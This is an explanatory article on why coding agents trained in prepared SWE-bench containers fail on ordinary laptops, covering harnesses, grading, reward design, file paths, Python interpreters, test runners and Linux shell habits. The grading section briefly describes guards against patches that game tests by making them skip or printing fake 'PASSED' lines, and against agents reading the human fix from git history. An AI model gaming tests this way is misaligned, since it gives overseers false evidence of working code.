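# Environment assumptions that break coding agents on unfamiliar machines

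## How coding agents are trained in prepared containers

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a language model that works on a software task in a loop of reading and editing files, running commands, and using the output to choose its next step. Programmers run these agents on their own Windows, macOS and Linux laptops, and on company servers that have their own rules. Training mostly happens on prepared Linux machines, where the project is in a known folder, its dependencies are installed and its tests run at the first attempt. An agent trained this way can bring environment assumptions to other machines. An environment assumption is a belief about the machine that the agent acts on without checking, such as that the project is in a particular folder or that a particular program is installed.

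### The agent, the harness and the container

The model only produces text. A second program, the harness (called a scaffold in some papers), supplies the model's prompt and tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns their output and decides when the run is over. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for training a coding agent, describes this loop formally. At step $k$ the model has a history $h_k$ of everything it has done and seen so far. It writes an action $a_k$, made up of some reasoning and a tool call. The harness executes the call and returns an observation $o_k$, such as printed output, an error log or the contents of a file. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$, which gives the probability of each possible next action given the history, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. The SWE-Master agent has basic tools for running shell commands,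 editing files and submitting, and the run ends when the model submits or reaches a step limit.

If the model did not learn a fact about a machine in training, it can only get that fact through $h_k$. Either the harness puts the fact in the prompt, or the model runs a command to find it.

The agent's commands run inside a container, which is an isolated file system and set of processes. Software such as Docker starts the container from an image, a fixed copy of a Linux installation with programs and files already in it. Every container started from the same image begins with the same files, and an operator can start many at once and delete them afterwards. The container, the task, the tools and the automatic grader together make up the training environment.

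### One task from start to grade

SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and later projects have copied many of its details. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub) with the change a human developer made to resolve it. One task, labelled django__django-13371, comes from the web framework Django. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a public store of SWE-bench images, reprinted the build scripts for this task, and they show the environment in which an agent starts work.

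The build has three layers, which SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* calls base, environment and instance images. The base layer is Ubuntu 22.04 with Miniconda, a tool for keeping separate sets of Python packages. The environment layer adds one such set, named "testbed", with Python 3.6 and Django's dependencies, and adds a line to the shell's startup file that activates it. The instance layer copies the Django repository into the folder `/testbed`, gives every user permission to change it, resets it to its state just before the human fix, and installs it so that edits take effect at once.

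A run begins when the harness starts a container from the instance image and shows the model the text of the issue. The model might list some files, search for the function at fault, write a short script that reproduces the bug, edit the code and run a few tests. In the training data of Song and colleagues, most successful runs on such tasks took between 20 and 60 turns. When the model submits, the harness runs `git diff`, which records the changes to the repository as a patch, a list of lines added and removed. Only the patch counts, and any package the model installed or setting it changed outside the repository disappears with the container.

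For grading, the SWE-bench harness copies the patch into a container, applies it to the original code and runs tests that belong to the human fix. The tests come in two lists:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They show whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after. They show whether the patch broke something else.

The harness then has to read the result out of a text log. As the code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* shows, it looks for marker lines around the test output, cuts out what lies between them, and hands the text to a parser written for that project's format. There are more than fifty such parsers, one of them for Django alone. The parser returns a status for each test, and the task counts as resolved only if both lists come out clean. In the notation of Song and colleagues, with $\mathcal{U}$ the full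 set of tests, $\mathcal{C}'$ the patched code and $V(\mathcal{C}', u_j)$ equal to 1 if test $u_j$ passes and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Resolved} = \mathbb{I}\Big[\sum_{u_j \in \mathcal{U}} V(\mathcal{C}', u_j) = |\mathcal{U}|\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a patch that passes all tests but one receives no reward.

Several rules in the code guard against false passes. A skipped fail-to-pass test counts as a failure, since otherwise a patch could get full marks by making the tests skip. The harness also compares the log with the test command's exit status, because a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines. Another check scans failed runs for signs that the container caused the failure, such as exhausted memory or an unreachable host. It labels two of the most common symptoms, a missing module and a run that collects no tests, "ambiguous" because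 either a broken image or a bad patch could produce them. The flag is only advice to the operator, and SWE-bench leaves the task unresolved whether or not the run is flagged, so a benchmark score can count some machine failures against the model.

### From grades to training

Developers also use the same grade to train models, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. Song and colleagues had two stronger models attempt each task between 3 and 12 times in containers. They discarded runs that failed the tests, exceeded 100 turns or 80,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or contained malformed tool calls. They also dropped tasks that the stronger models always or never solved. About 12,600 runs remained, and the student model learned to reproduce the actions in them step by step. The training loss excludes the container's output, so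 the student gets no direct practice at predicting what the machine will print.

Reinforcement learning comes second. Here the model attempts tasks itself, and the training algorithm makes the actions in well-rewarded runs more likely. The reward is a number that the grader assigns to the run, in the simplest case 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers validated, the model that Song and colleagues started from scored below 10%. It reached 57.8% after imitation and 61.4% after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain in this case came from copying runs that had succeeded in prepared containers. (Other developers may split the work differently, and the leading companies publish much less about theirs.)

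Training code often reuses graders from benchmarks. AgentFly, a framework for training agents, has users install SWE-bench's grading harness and log parsers from R2E-Gym, one of the training datasets Song and colleagues used. This reuse can also bring the benchmark's conventions into training.

### What the builder has already decided

Most of the environment is set up before the model receives the Django issue. The working directory is `/testbed`, and commands run in bash as root, the Linux administrator account, which can change anything. The shell's active environment has Python 3.6 and the packages that this version of Django needs. A configuration file holds the test command for each version of each project. Whoever starts the container sets the network connection and the time limit, which are not part of the image.

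These choices vary more from task to task than the common layout suggests. In the scripts that Epoch AI reprinted, some releases of matplotlib, a plotting library, get Python 3.8 and older ones get Python 3.5. The harness also runs the older releases' tests from an ordinary account instead of root. An engineer at Epoch AI lost a day to a similar difference. He set `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR=1` for the package installer pip in every image, as current documentation advises, and some images stopped building. The oldest tasks use versions of pip from before release 19, which crash on that value, while a value of 0 worked in every image. He had assumed that every image used the same version of pip because they shared a base image.

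*SWE-CHAIN* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents update a Python package through a series of releases, starting each one from their own previous work. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) train and test agents that judge whether a reviewer's comment on code is technically correct. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, ask agents to build whole projects in 12 programming languages from vague requirements.

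| Setup | Project folder | Account and write access | Network and packages | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Django task, as reprinted by Epoch AI | `/testbed` | Root; any user may write to the project | Packages ready; the operator decides on the network | Patch applied to the original code, then tests |
| *SWE-CHAIN* | `/app` | Ordinary user | Install commands off; pypi.org and some code hosts blocked | Tests in a separate container |
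| CRJudgeBench, by Pan and colleagues | `/testbed/repo` | System files read-only; project and `/tmp` writable | No network | True-or-false verdict against a human label |
| ICAE-Bench, by Peng and colleagues | A path named in the prompt | Root | Network on; the agent installs what is missing | Fresh container, no guaranteed network, earlier installs gone |

Each row describes a stable environment, and a habit that works in one can fail in another. Agents are expected to install missing packages in ICAE-Bench, are forbidden to in SWE-CHAIN, and cannot download them from the internet in CRJudgeBench. File paths can differ even for the same tasks. Terminal Agent's *SWE-Bench Task Design* puts SWE-bench repositories in `/app/testbed` instead of `/testbed`. Time limits also differ. Pan and colleagues allowed 30 model calls and 900 seconds per task when they collected their first training runs.

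ICAE-Bench comes closest to making the agent think about a second machine. Peng and colleagues tell the agent to avoid absolute paths (full addresses such as `/testbed/setup.py`) and to script every installation step, because grading starts from a clean container. On a 50-task subset, GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of test cases when it started from a plain image for the programming language, and 28.4% when the image already held the original project's dependencies. The model wrote far more code when it had more components available, and Peng and colleagues link the lower score to this over-building. The comparison shows that changing the image can move a score by nine points on the same tasks, but it covers only one model under one reasoning limit, so it is weak evidence on whether ready-made dependencies help or hurt in general.

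### Why builders fix these things

The first reason for using containers is to make grades comparable across machines. SWE-bench originally relied on conda environments alone. *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) reports that results varied with the platform and each user's configuration, even after the team had pinned package versions, so the project moved to Docker. Epoch AI points out that even with containers, two images built months apart can differ because the build scripts mostly leave dependency versions unspecified, and a build fails if an old package is no longer online. Its own attempt produced 2,290 of the 2,294 images. Storing finished images avoids the problem for everyone who uses the same store.

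Build time and storage push in the same direction. According to Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*, a first run that has to build all 500 images can take up to several hours and about 280 GB of storage. Epoch AI cut the storage for those images from 189 to 30 GiB, largely by letting tasks share more layers, and could then run the whole set in 62 to 73 minutes on a single 32-core machine. Sharing only works when tasks are alike. The 850 Django tasks in SWE-bench use 12 environment images, and SWE-smith, another of the datasets that Song and colleagues used, has 14,103 tasks on 114 images.

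Training multiplies the resources needed because each task takes many attempts, which have to run in parallel if training is to finish in reasonable time. Song and colleagues spread about 13,000 container images over a group of machines and sent each request to the machine that held the image it needed. This is much simpler when every container responds to the same commands in the same way.

Builders also have to stop the agent from finding the human fix, which is public and can be in the repository's history. Song and colleagues therefore disabled `git log` and `git show`, which programmers use daily to read a project's history, but left the network on so that agents could install packages. *SWE-CHAIN* blocks code hosts and the main Python package registry for the same reason. Measures like these make the grade more trustworthy, but they also make the container less like an ordinary developer's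 machine, where the history is readable and the registry is usually reachable.

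## How a fixed training condition becomes an assumption

A coding agent has no reason to check something that never changes. On SWE-bench tasks, where the repository is in `/testbed`, looking around first only uses up a step. After thousands of such tasks, the model habitually goes straight to `/testbed`, and it may do the same on a machine where the repository is somewhere else.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how much agents depend on conditions like this. They had GPT-5.5 solve tasks through shell commands and listed the conditions each successful run had relied on. They then changed one of those conditions, for example by making a folder read-only, and kept the changed task only if the original solution now failed and an adapted one passed. On one set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% on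 the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows why training can produce this dependence. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, and real training is messier. Suppose an agent is about to run a command that relies on an environment assumption. Let $q$ be the chance that the assumption is false, $L$ the cost of acting on it when it is false, and $c$ the cost of an environment check, with both costs in agent steps. An agent that checks pays $c$ every time. An agent that doesn't check pays $L$ with probability $q$, which is $qL$ on average. Checking therefore pays only if

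$$qL > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a check takes 1 step and a false assumption wastes 8 ($L = 8$), checking saves steps on average once the condition varies enough to make the assumption false in more than 12.5% of episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). In a fixed environment the assumption is never false ($q = 0$), so a check wastes a step however large $L$ is.

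Developers sometimes push $q$ towards 0 on purpose. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team updates dependencies and edits configuration in its training repositories in advance, so that its coding model uses its attempts to work on the code. The team also warns that training only in a fixed harness and a clean sandbox can make a model overfit to the interface and recover poorly from failures.

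With a plain pass-or-fail reward, a needless check costs nothing unless the run hits its step limit. Limits can be tight, though. Under the cap of 30 model calls that Pan and colleagues used for their first training runs, five checks would take up a sixth of the budget. Some developers also charge for length directly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, subtracts a penalty from the reward of its Composer 2 model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, here with $s$ for one of its two constants:

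$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-s}-1}{k(1-s)}, \qquad C'(x) = (1+kx)^{-s}$$

The input $x$ is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, while $k$ and $s$ set the curvature. The derivative $C'(x)$ is the added penalty per unit of effort. It is highest at the start of a run and falls as the run lengthens, so a check adds the most penalty on short, easy tasks. Cursor found that such penalties taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel, which is one way to reduce the penalty for checks.

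Even a tiny penalty can matter a lot under some training algorithms. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model attempts each task several times and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give the usual form. Each attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets an advantage $A_i$, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the actions in it:

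$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose four attempts all pass, but two of them include a check that costs 0.02 of reward. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.98, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two passes and two complete failures would give exactly the same advantages. So once a model passes a task reliably, dividing by the standard deviation turns a small charge for checking into a full-strength push against it. (Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division, which weakens this effect.)

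A penalty can instead allow some extra calls. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a task that needs 4 tool calls has a budget of 6 before the penalty applies. The paper's stated reason is that a flat penalty punishes legitimate information gathering. In the terms above, $c$ is close to 0 for the first two extra calls.

### What the inequality leaves out

The value of 8 steps for $L$ is roughly in line with the only roughly comparable measurement. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open harness, and found that 43.9% included at least one tool call that relied on something false, such as a file or module that didn't exist. In about 70% of the 1,606 cases where the outcome could be traced, the agent recovered, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30%, it never retried the command successfully, continued for a median of 18 steps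 and failed the task. Weighting 3 and 18 by these shares gives about 7.5 steps. Medians don't really combine like this, and the false assumption may not have caused the failures, so the figure only suggests that 8 is a reasonable size.

Some errors also do little harm, which an average doesn't show. If a failed command takes one step and its error message reveals the fix, then $L = c$ and a separate check can never save steps. Running `pytest` to see whether it is installed is often the best check available.

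A check can also inform many later steps. Suppose ten assumptions are each false 2% of the time. Checking any one of them takes one step and saves 0.16 steps on average, so it isn't worth doing. A single command that prints all ten facts, including the operating system, shell and Python version, also takes one step but saves 1.6. The inequality undervalues this kind of check because it covers only one assumption at a time.

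Errors in the checks, however, make checking less worthwhile. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents write rules for how to act and checks on the assumptions behind those rules. The checks raised false alarms in 21% of unchanged episodes of Seaquest, a video game. If an environment check raised false alarms that often and each one wasted two steps, the break-even point in the example would rise from 12.5% to about 17%.

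A bigger problem is that training may not teach a model to weigh these tradeoffs at all. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study an agent that must find a prize in one of several boxes, where each look inside a box multiplies the final reward by $\gamma$. The best policy is to stop looking once the agent assigns one box a probability above $\gamma$. This is the same inequality with the whole reward at stake ($L = 1$) and $c = 1 - \gamma$. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to read data files whose format it could either test or guess from the filename. They varied the relative penalties for tests and code runs, but after reinforcement learning the model tested before its first attempt in every run, regardless of the penalties. It adapted to them only when the prompt included estimated probabilities for each format.

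The model in that experiment learned to check because file formats varied from task to task. The result still suggests that reinforcement learning can leave a model with one policy that suits its training environment on average, which it then applies everywhere. If so, an agent trained where $q$ was 0 would not start checking just because $q$ is higher on a user's laptop. This is one small model on an artificial task, so I would not rely on it too heavily.

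### Loud, silent and misread failures

$L$ depends largely on how the failure appears. A loud failure produces a message that names the problem, such as "command not found" for a missing program, so the agent can usually try something else straight away. Shan and colleagues found their cases through error messages, so their three-step median mostly describes loud failures.

In a silent failure, the command runs without an error but uses the wrong program or file. Suppose a project needs Python 3.6 and the agent runs its tests with the machine's default Python 3.12. The tests pass, the agent reports success, and the user later finds that the new code crashes on 3.6. The agent had no error to recover from, so $L$ is the harm from a bug that someone else has to find. Training can hide this harm because SWE-bench grades only the patch, so an agent that used the wrong interpreter still gets full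 marks if its patch happens to be right.

Silent failures are also hard to count. Of the 9,595 false assumptions that Shan and colleagues confirmed, 43% concerned files and folders, 42% concerned Python modules and the names inside them, and only four cases concerned the version of a dependency or the language runtime. A low number is expected because prepared containers come with matching versions, but a wrong version that ran without an error would not appear in the count.

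In a misread failure, the agent sees an error but draws the wrong conclusion from it. In a sandbox with no network, pip can end its output with "No matching distribution found", which reads as if the package didn't exist. The agent might then try another version, switch to a different package or remove the import from the code.

Singh and colleagues found that strong and weak agents differ more in how often they diagnose a change than in how often they notice it. They used a judge built on GPT-5.5 to label each turn of the runs on changed tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 then diagnosed it in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Because GPT-5.5 was also one of the two agents being judged, the exact gap deserves some caution.

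Agents can also ignore useful information in their command output. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put a file with the full solution in the agent's working folder. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of shell tasks, the file appeared in the agent's command output in 79–81% of runs, but the agent opened or ran it in only 37–50%. The researchers propose that tool output in training demonstrations always fits the expert's plan, so models learn to look for the fact they need and ignore anything unexpected, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, a warning in the output may not be enough to correct a false assumption.

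### Four causes that look alike

Suppose an agent on a Windows laptop keeps writing commands for bash, the usual Linux shell, and they fail. This behaviour could have at least four causes, and they need different fixes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Habit from agent training | Run the same model before and after agent training | The error appears or becomes more common after training |
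| Pretraining text that mostly shows Linux | Ask the model for commands before agent training, with and without naming the system | It writes bash by default and switches when told |
| Missing knowledge | State the operating system and shell in the prompt | The error continues |
| A harness that offers only one shell | Keep the model and machine, and add a tool for the Windows shell | The error goes away |

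The easiest test is to state the fact in the prompt. When Singh and colleagues told agents exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the agents regained 71.7% of the lost performance on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing about the change in advance. Some of the rest comes from the task itself, which can be harder after the change even for an agent that understands it. The test can't distinguish a training habit from a pretraining bias, because a reminder may override either one.

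Comparing a model before and after agent training should help show whether training creates the assumption. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on unchanged tasks. Its success rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed versions. The gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the model kept about a fifth of its success under changed conditions both before and after training. With another training method, ECHO, it kept 38%. These results show that ordinary training fails to close the gap, but they are weak evidence that training creates it. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a training effect for one condition, the harness, because fine-tuned models varied more across harnesses than their base models did.

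Engländer and colleagues point out that a model fresh from pretraining cannot operate as an agent, so any usable starting model has already had some further training. This affects one of their conclusions. When they added a file-editing tool to a harness that had offered only bash, agents became less likely to use a solution they had found. The relative drop was between 13.7% and 48.3% even in a model whose fine-tuning runs had never included that tool, and they infer that the pattern comes from pretraining. But they had started from Command A Reasoning, which Cohere had already released as a model for agents, so its earlier agent training could be the source instead.

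In the same experiment, the agent's behaviour changed while the model's weights stayed the same, so the harness needs its own test. The harness and prompt can determine which shell the agent uses before the model writes anything. A training prompt printed in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) tells the model that it has an Ubuntu Linux system and gives it bash as the only way to run commands. Writing bash is the correct response to that prompt, so if a developer reuses the prompt on Windows, the resulting errors reveal little about what the model knows.

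Most published studies do not separate the four causes. They usually run an agent under familiar and changed conditions and report the difference, or they swap one harness for another, which changes the prompt, the tools and the output format together. A fuller design would compare the model before and after agent training, with and without the fact in the prompt, and with the old and new tools. That makes eight combinations per task, and none of the studies described here ran all of them.

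## File paths, language versions and test runners

Before fixing a bug, an agent has to know where the repository is, which interpreter (the program that executes the code) to use, and which command runs the tests. SWE-bench containers set all three in advance. On a developer's laptop, the repository can be anywhere, several versions of Python can be installed, and the project may have its own test command. None of the studies described here changes only the working directory or only the interpreter, so there are no good figures on how often agents fail for these reasons. The available evidence comes from how the tools ordinarily behave and from some experiments that change related conditions.

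### Container paths and remembered paths

If an agent uses `/testbed` in a command on a machine without that folder, it gets "No such file or directory" and can recover with `pwd`, which prints the current folder. The mistake does more harm when the agent writes the path into a file, such as a test that opens `/testbed/tests/data.json`, because that test works only on machines with the same folder.

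Some path errors produce no error message. Developers often keep two copies of a repository, one per branch. An "editable" installation of a Python package records the absolute path of one copy, so the tests can import that copy while an agent edits the other. The edits then have no effect on the test results, and the agent may keep rewriting a correct fix. Printing the package's `__file__` value from inside a test shows which copy Python loaded.

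Virtual environments, which are folders holding one project's Python packages, also contain absolute paths. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had to copy each environment to the exact path where it was built, because changing its internal paths would break it. Renaming the project folder on a laptop has a similar effect. The file `.venv/bin/pytest` still exists, but its first line points to an interpreter at the old path, and an agent can misread the resulting error to mean that pytest is missing. Running `.venv/bin/python -m pytest` usually still works.

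Models can also name some file paths correctly without having seen the machine. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The best, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and for 70% of those whose issue contained no file path or import statement. It got 47% on comparable issues from popular projects outside SWE-bench, and 50% on mostly newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects.

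The 20-point drop in o3's score from the old issues to the newer ones suggests that much of its advantage came from remembering particular issues and their fixes. If it had only learned where the SWE-bench projects keep their code, it should have done about as well on both. The remaining 50% is close to the result for other popular projects, so it probably reflects general knowledge of how such projects are laid out and some good guesses based on names.

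Remembering a repository's layout is different from assuming a particular container's paths. The path `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py` is relative to the top of the repository, so it is correct on any machine that has the right release of scikit-learn. Memory of a layout fails when the project changes (later releases call the file `_ridge.py`) or when the project is private and the model has never seen it. `/testbed` depends on how the machine is set up, so it can be wrong on another machine even when the project is the same.

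In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiar names help coding agents. They put a translator between the agent and the repository. It renamed the project's paths, modules and functions in everything the agent saw, and restored the original names in the agent's commands. Success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 7.4 points for the three models they tested this way, and the number of actions rose by 33% to 112%. In one Django task, with the code also reordered and partly rewritten, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

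The renaming could also have made the tasks inherently harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues applied all their changes to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the changes. On SWE-bench Verified, the same changes had reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, so the result is encouraging but not decisive. Neither experiment tested moving the repository to another folder.

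### Which interpreter a command gets

When an agent types `python`, the shell searches the folders listed in `PATH` and runs the first match. In a SWE-bench container, the project's environment comes first, so `python` and `pip` both belong to the project. On laptops, several tools determine which `python` runs, and each can fail in a different way.

| Tool | How it selects a version | How an agent can get the wrong one |
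|---|---|---|
| Virtual environment | Activation puts the environment's programs first in `PATH` for one shell session | The agent never activates it, or the harness starts a new shell for each command and loses the activation |
| conda | `conda activate` does the same for a named environment | The agent's shell has not loaded conda's setup code, so activation fails and the old interpreter stays in use |
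| pyenv | `python` is a stand-in program that looks for a `.python-version` file in the current folder and those above it | The agent runs the command from another folder |
| nvm, for Node.js | A shell function switches versions after `nvm use` | The function often loads only in interactive shells, so the agent gets whatever Node.js is in `PATH` |

The command name can also cause problems. Many Linux systems have `python3` but no `python` outside an activated environment, so the agent's first attempt fails with "command not found". It then tries `python3`, which usually runs the system's interpreter instead of the project's, with no error message to flag the mistake.

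`pip` and `pytest` are separate programs, and `PATH` can lead to `pip` in one environment and `pytest` in another. The agent installs a package, sees a success message, and then gets `ModuleNotFoundError` for the same package when it runs the tests. It may reinstall the package several times or decide that the package is broken. Running `python -m pip` and `python -m pytest` ensures that both use the same interpreter, though that interpreter can still be the wrong one.

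### One bug fix on a laptop with two Pythons

This example is made up, but the version difference behind it is real. A developer has an invoicing program in `/home/ana/invoices`. The company's server runs Python 3.9, so the project folder has a virtual environment, `.venv`, with Python 3.9 and pytest. The developer's laptop defaults to Python 3.12, which is managed by pyenv and doesn't have pytest. `.venv` is not active when the agent starts.

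According to the issue, importing an invoice crashes with the message "Invalid isoformat string: '2026-05-01T10:00:00Z'". This happens because `datetime.fromisoformat` accepts the final `Z` only in Python 3.11 and later.

| Command | Output | Agent's inference | Check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cd /testbed` | `No such file or directory` | The repository is somewhere else (correct) | `pwd` |
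| `python -m pytest` | `/home/ana/.pyenv/versions/3.12.4/bin/python: No module named pytest` | The project's environment lacks pytest | `ls -a`, which shows `.venv` |
| `python -m pip install pytest` | `Successfully installed ... pytest-8.3.4` | The environment is ready | `cat .venv/pyvenv.cfg`, which shows `version = 3.9.18` |
| `python -c "from invoices import parse_date; print(parse_date('2026-05-01T10:00:00Z'))"` | `2026-05-01 10:00:00+00:00` | Date parsing works, so the importer must be passing on stray spaces | The same command with `.venv/bin/python`, which crashes as the issue describes |
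| `python -m pytest`, after the agent makes the importer strip spaces and adds a test | `15 passed` | The bug is gone | `.venv/bin/python -m pytest`, where the new test fails |

The agent reports success, but the server still crashes on the next invoice. The agent makes the decisive mistake in the second row, where it treats the missing pytest as a fact about the project, even though the error message gives the full path of the interpreter that lacks it. When the agent installs pytest, it removes the only symptom of the mistake, and every later command succeeds.

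Installing the missing package and trusting the tests would have been reasonable in a container with a single Python. On this machine, running `ls -a && cat .venv/pyvenv.cfg` at the start would have shown both the environment and its Python version. The agent could also have checked the top of pytest's output, where the Python version normally appears. Engländer and colleagues found that agents often leave a visible solution file unused, which suggests that a version number in a header is easy to miss too.

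### Finding the project's own test command

Pytest is a sensible first guess for a Python project, and it can also run most tests written for unittest, the test runner that comes with Python. That makes the assumption cheap most of the time, but there are several common exceptions:

- Django has its own script, `tests/runtests.py`, which loads the settings its tests need. Plain pytest typically stops with an error about missing settings, which an agent can mistake for a fault in the code.
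- A project that uses tox runs its tests in separate environments, often one per Python version. Running pytest directly covers only the version that happens to be active.
- A Makefile or wrapper script may start a database or set variables first. Without those steps, dozens of tests can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the patch.

A runner can also find no tests. Before Python 3.12, unittest reported this as "Ran 0 tests" followed by "OK" and exited as if everything had passed. An agent that checks only the "OK" or the exit status would count that as a pass.

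In a monorepo, a repository that holds several programs, no single test runner covers everything. If a Python service and a TypeScript website share a data format, an agent might change the format, run pytest from the top folder and see every test pass. But pytest doesn't run the website's tests, which need a different runner, probably started from a different folder.

People who automate environment setup have the agent find each repository's test command instead of assuming one. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, has an agent first inspect each repository and record the language runtime, the dependency manager, the rules for finding test files and the command for running a single test file. *EnvPilot* (2026), an agent that sets up repositories, prompts its model to choose the test framework from the repository's contents and its continuous integration (CI) files,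 and to look at files such as `Makefile` and `tox.ini`. CI files are a good place to start because the CI service runs the commands in them on every proposed change.

Environment setup usually happens before a coding agent starts its task, so the agent gets little practice at it. Task selection may add to the problem. *RepoClean* excludes some repositories at the planning stage, where its agent assesses whether an automated test environment is feasible. If other benchmark builders do the same, projects with unusual test setups will be rarer in benchmarks than on developers' machines.

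When Peng and colleagues put ready-to-run example tests in the agent's folder on their 50-task subset, GLM-5.1 passed 61.8% of the test cases, compared with 37.4% when it could get the same examples only by asking a simulated user. The agent also no longer had to collect and assemble the examples, so not having to work out the test command accounts for only part of the 24-point gain.

### Training in one setting and testing in another

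SWE-MiniSandbox comes closest to a controlled change of interpreter, although Yuan and colleagues built it to save resources. It replaces each task's container with a private folder that Linux presents to the agent as the whole file system, and it keeps the project's packages in a virtual environment of about 100 MB. On one large training set, this setup took about 5% of the storage that container images need.

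The agent sees almost the same machine in both settings. The repository is in `/testbed` either way, and in the paper's examples, the file viewer and a Python script gave matching results. The top of pytest's output differs. In the container, it shows Python 3.10.16 and pytest 8.3.4, with an interpreter under `/opt/miniconda3/envs/testbed`. In the sandbox, it shows Python 3.10.9 and pytest 9.0.2, with a much longer interpreter path under `/home/smith/shared_venv`.

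Yuan and colleagues collected 5,000 successful runs of a teacher model, independently in each setting, and fine-tuned small Qwen2.5-Coder models on them. They then used reinforcement learning in each setting to train these models further, along with SWE-agent-7B, which others had already fine-tuned. Finally, they tested every model on SWE-bench Verified in the official containers.

| Model | Trained in containers | Trained in the sandbox |
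|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| SWE-agent-7B | 16.4% | 16.8% |

The largest difference is three tasks out of 500, so training with another interpreter path and slightly different versions did no measurable harm. This is reassuring about small differences but is weak evidence about laptops, because the agent never had to find the repository or choose between two Python installations. The scores are also so low that a modest loss would be hard to see. Nobody tested the reverse case by running the container-trained models as agents in the sandbox.

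The same project shows how package versions can mislead an agent. In one task from xarray, a data-analysis library, 1,753 tests passed in the sandbox and one failed, probably because of a different version of the pint package. In a task from the astronomy library astropy, a test file failed to load because a newer package had deprecated a function that the plotting library matplotlib still called. Neither failure was related to the issue the agent was supposed to fix. An agent that first saw them after editing the code might well blame its own patch, so agents should run the tests once before changing anything.

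### When an earlier check goes out of date

A check describes the machine only at the moment the agent runs it. If the developer rebuilds `.venv` with another version of Python while the agent is working, the version the agent found earlier is now wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied changes of this general kind in *SWE-Shift*. They saved an agent's state partway through a task and continued from it twice, once with nothing changed and once after changing something that mattered. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of 17 systems, succeeded in 67.4% of the unchanged continuations and 24.8% of the changed ones.

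In the group of scenarios that changed a running process, a network port, a cache or a similar resource, 16 of the 17 systems never succeeded in both continuations. Failing any one of several checks counted as failure, and some scenarios gave the agent no general shell to investigate with, so a zero here doesn't mean that agents can't cope when something changes on a laptop.

In a follow-up test on five systems, Huang and colleagues told the agent about the change, then also let it refresh its view of the current state, and finally also removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised success in both continuations by 6.0 to 8.7 points, and removing the old conversation produced the largest gain for four of the five systems. Part of the cause seems to be that old command output can lead an agent to keep relying on outdated facts, even after it has had a chance to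 look again.

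## Linux habits on Windows and macOS

An agent that finds the repository and the right interpreter can still fail by writing a Linux command on a different operating system. Linux containers normally come with bash and the GNU utilities, such as `sed` (which edits text), `grep` (which searches it) and `date`. macOS uses zsh by default and has versions of these utilities from BSD, another Unix family, which accept different options. Windows doesn't come with these utilities, and its usual shell, PowerShell, has its own commands and syntax.

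The table shows the result of three ordinary commands on each system. The project's Python environment is active in every case, and the Windows message for `sed` is shortened.

| Command | Linux (bash, GNU) | macOS (zsh, BSD) | Windows PowerShell 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sed -i 's/debug/info/' app.conf` | Edits the file and prints nothing | `sed: 1: "app.conf": command a expects \ followed by text` | `The term 'sed' is not recognized` |
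| `pip install -e .[dev]` | Installs the project with its development packages | `zsh: no matches found: .[dev]` | Same as Linux |
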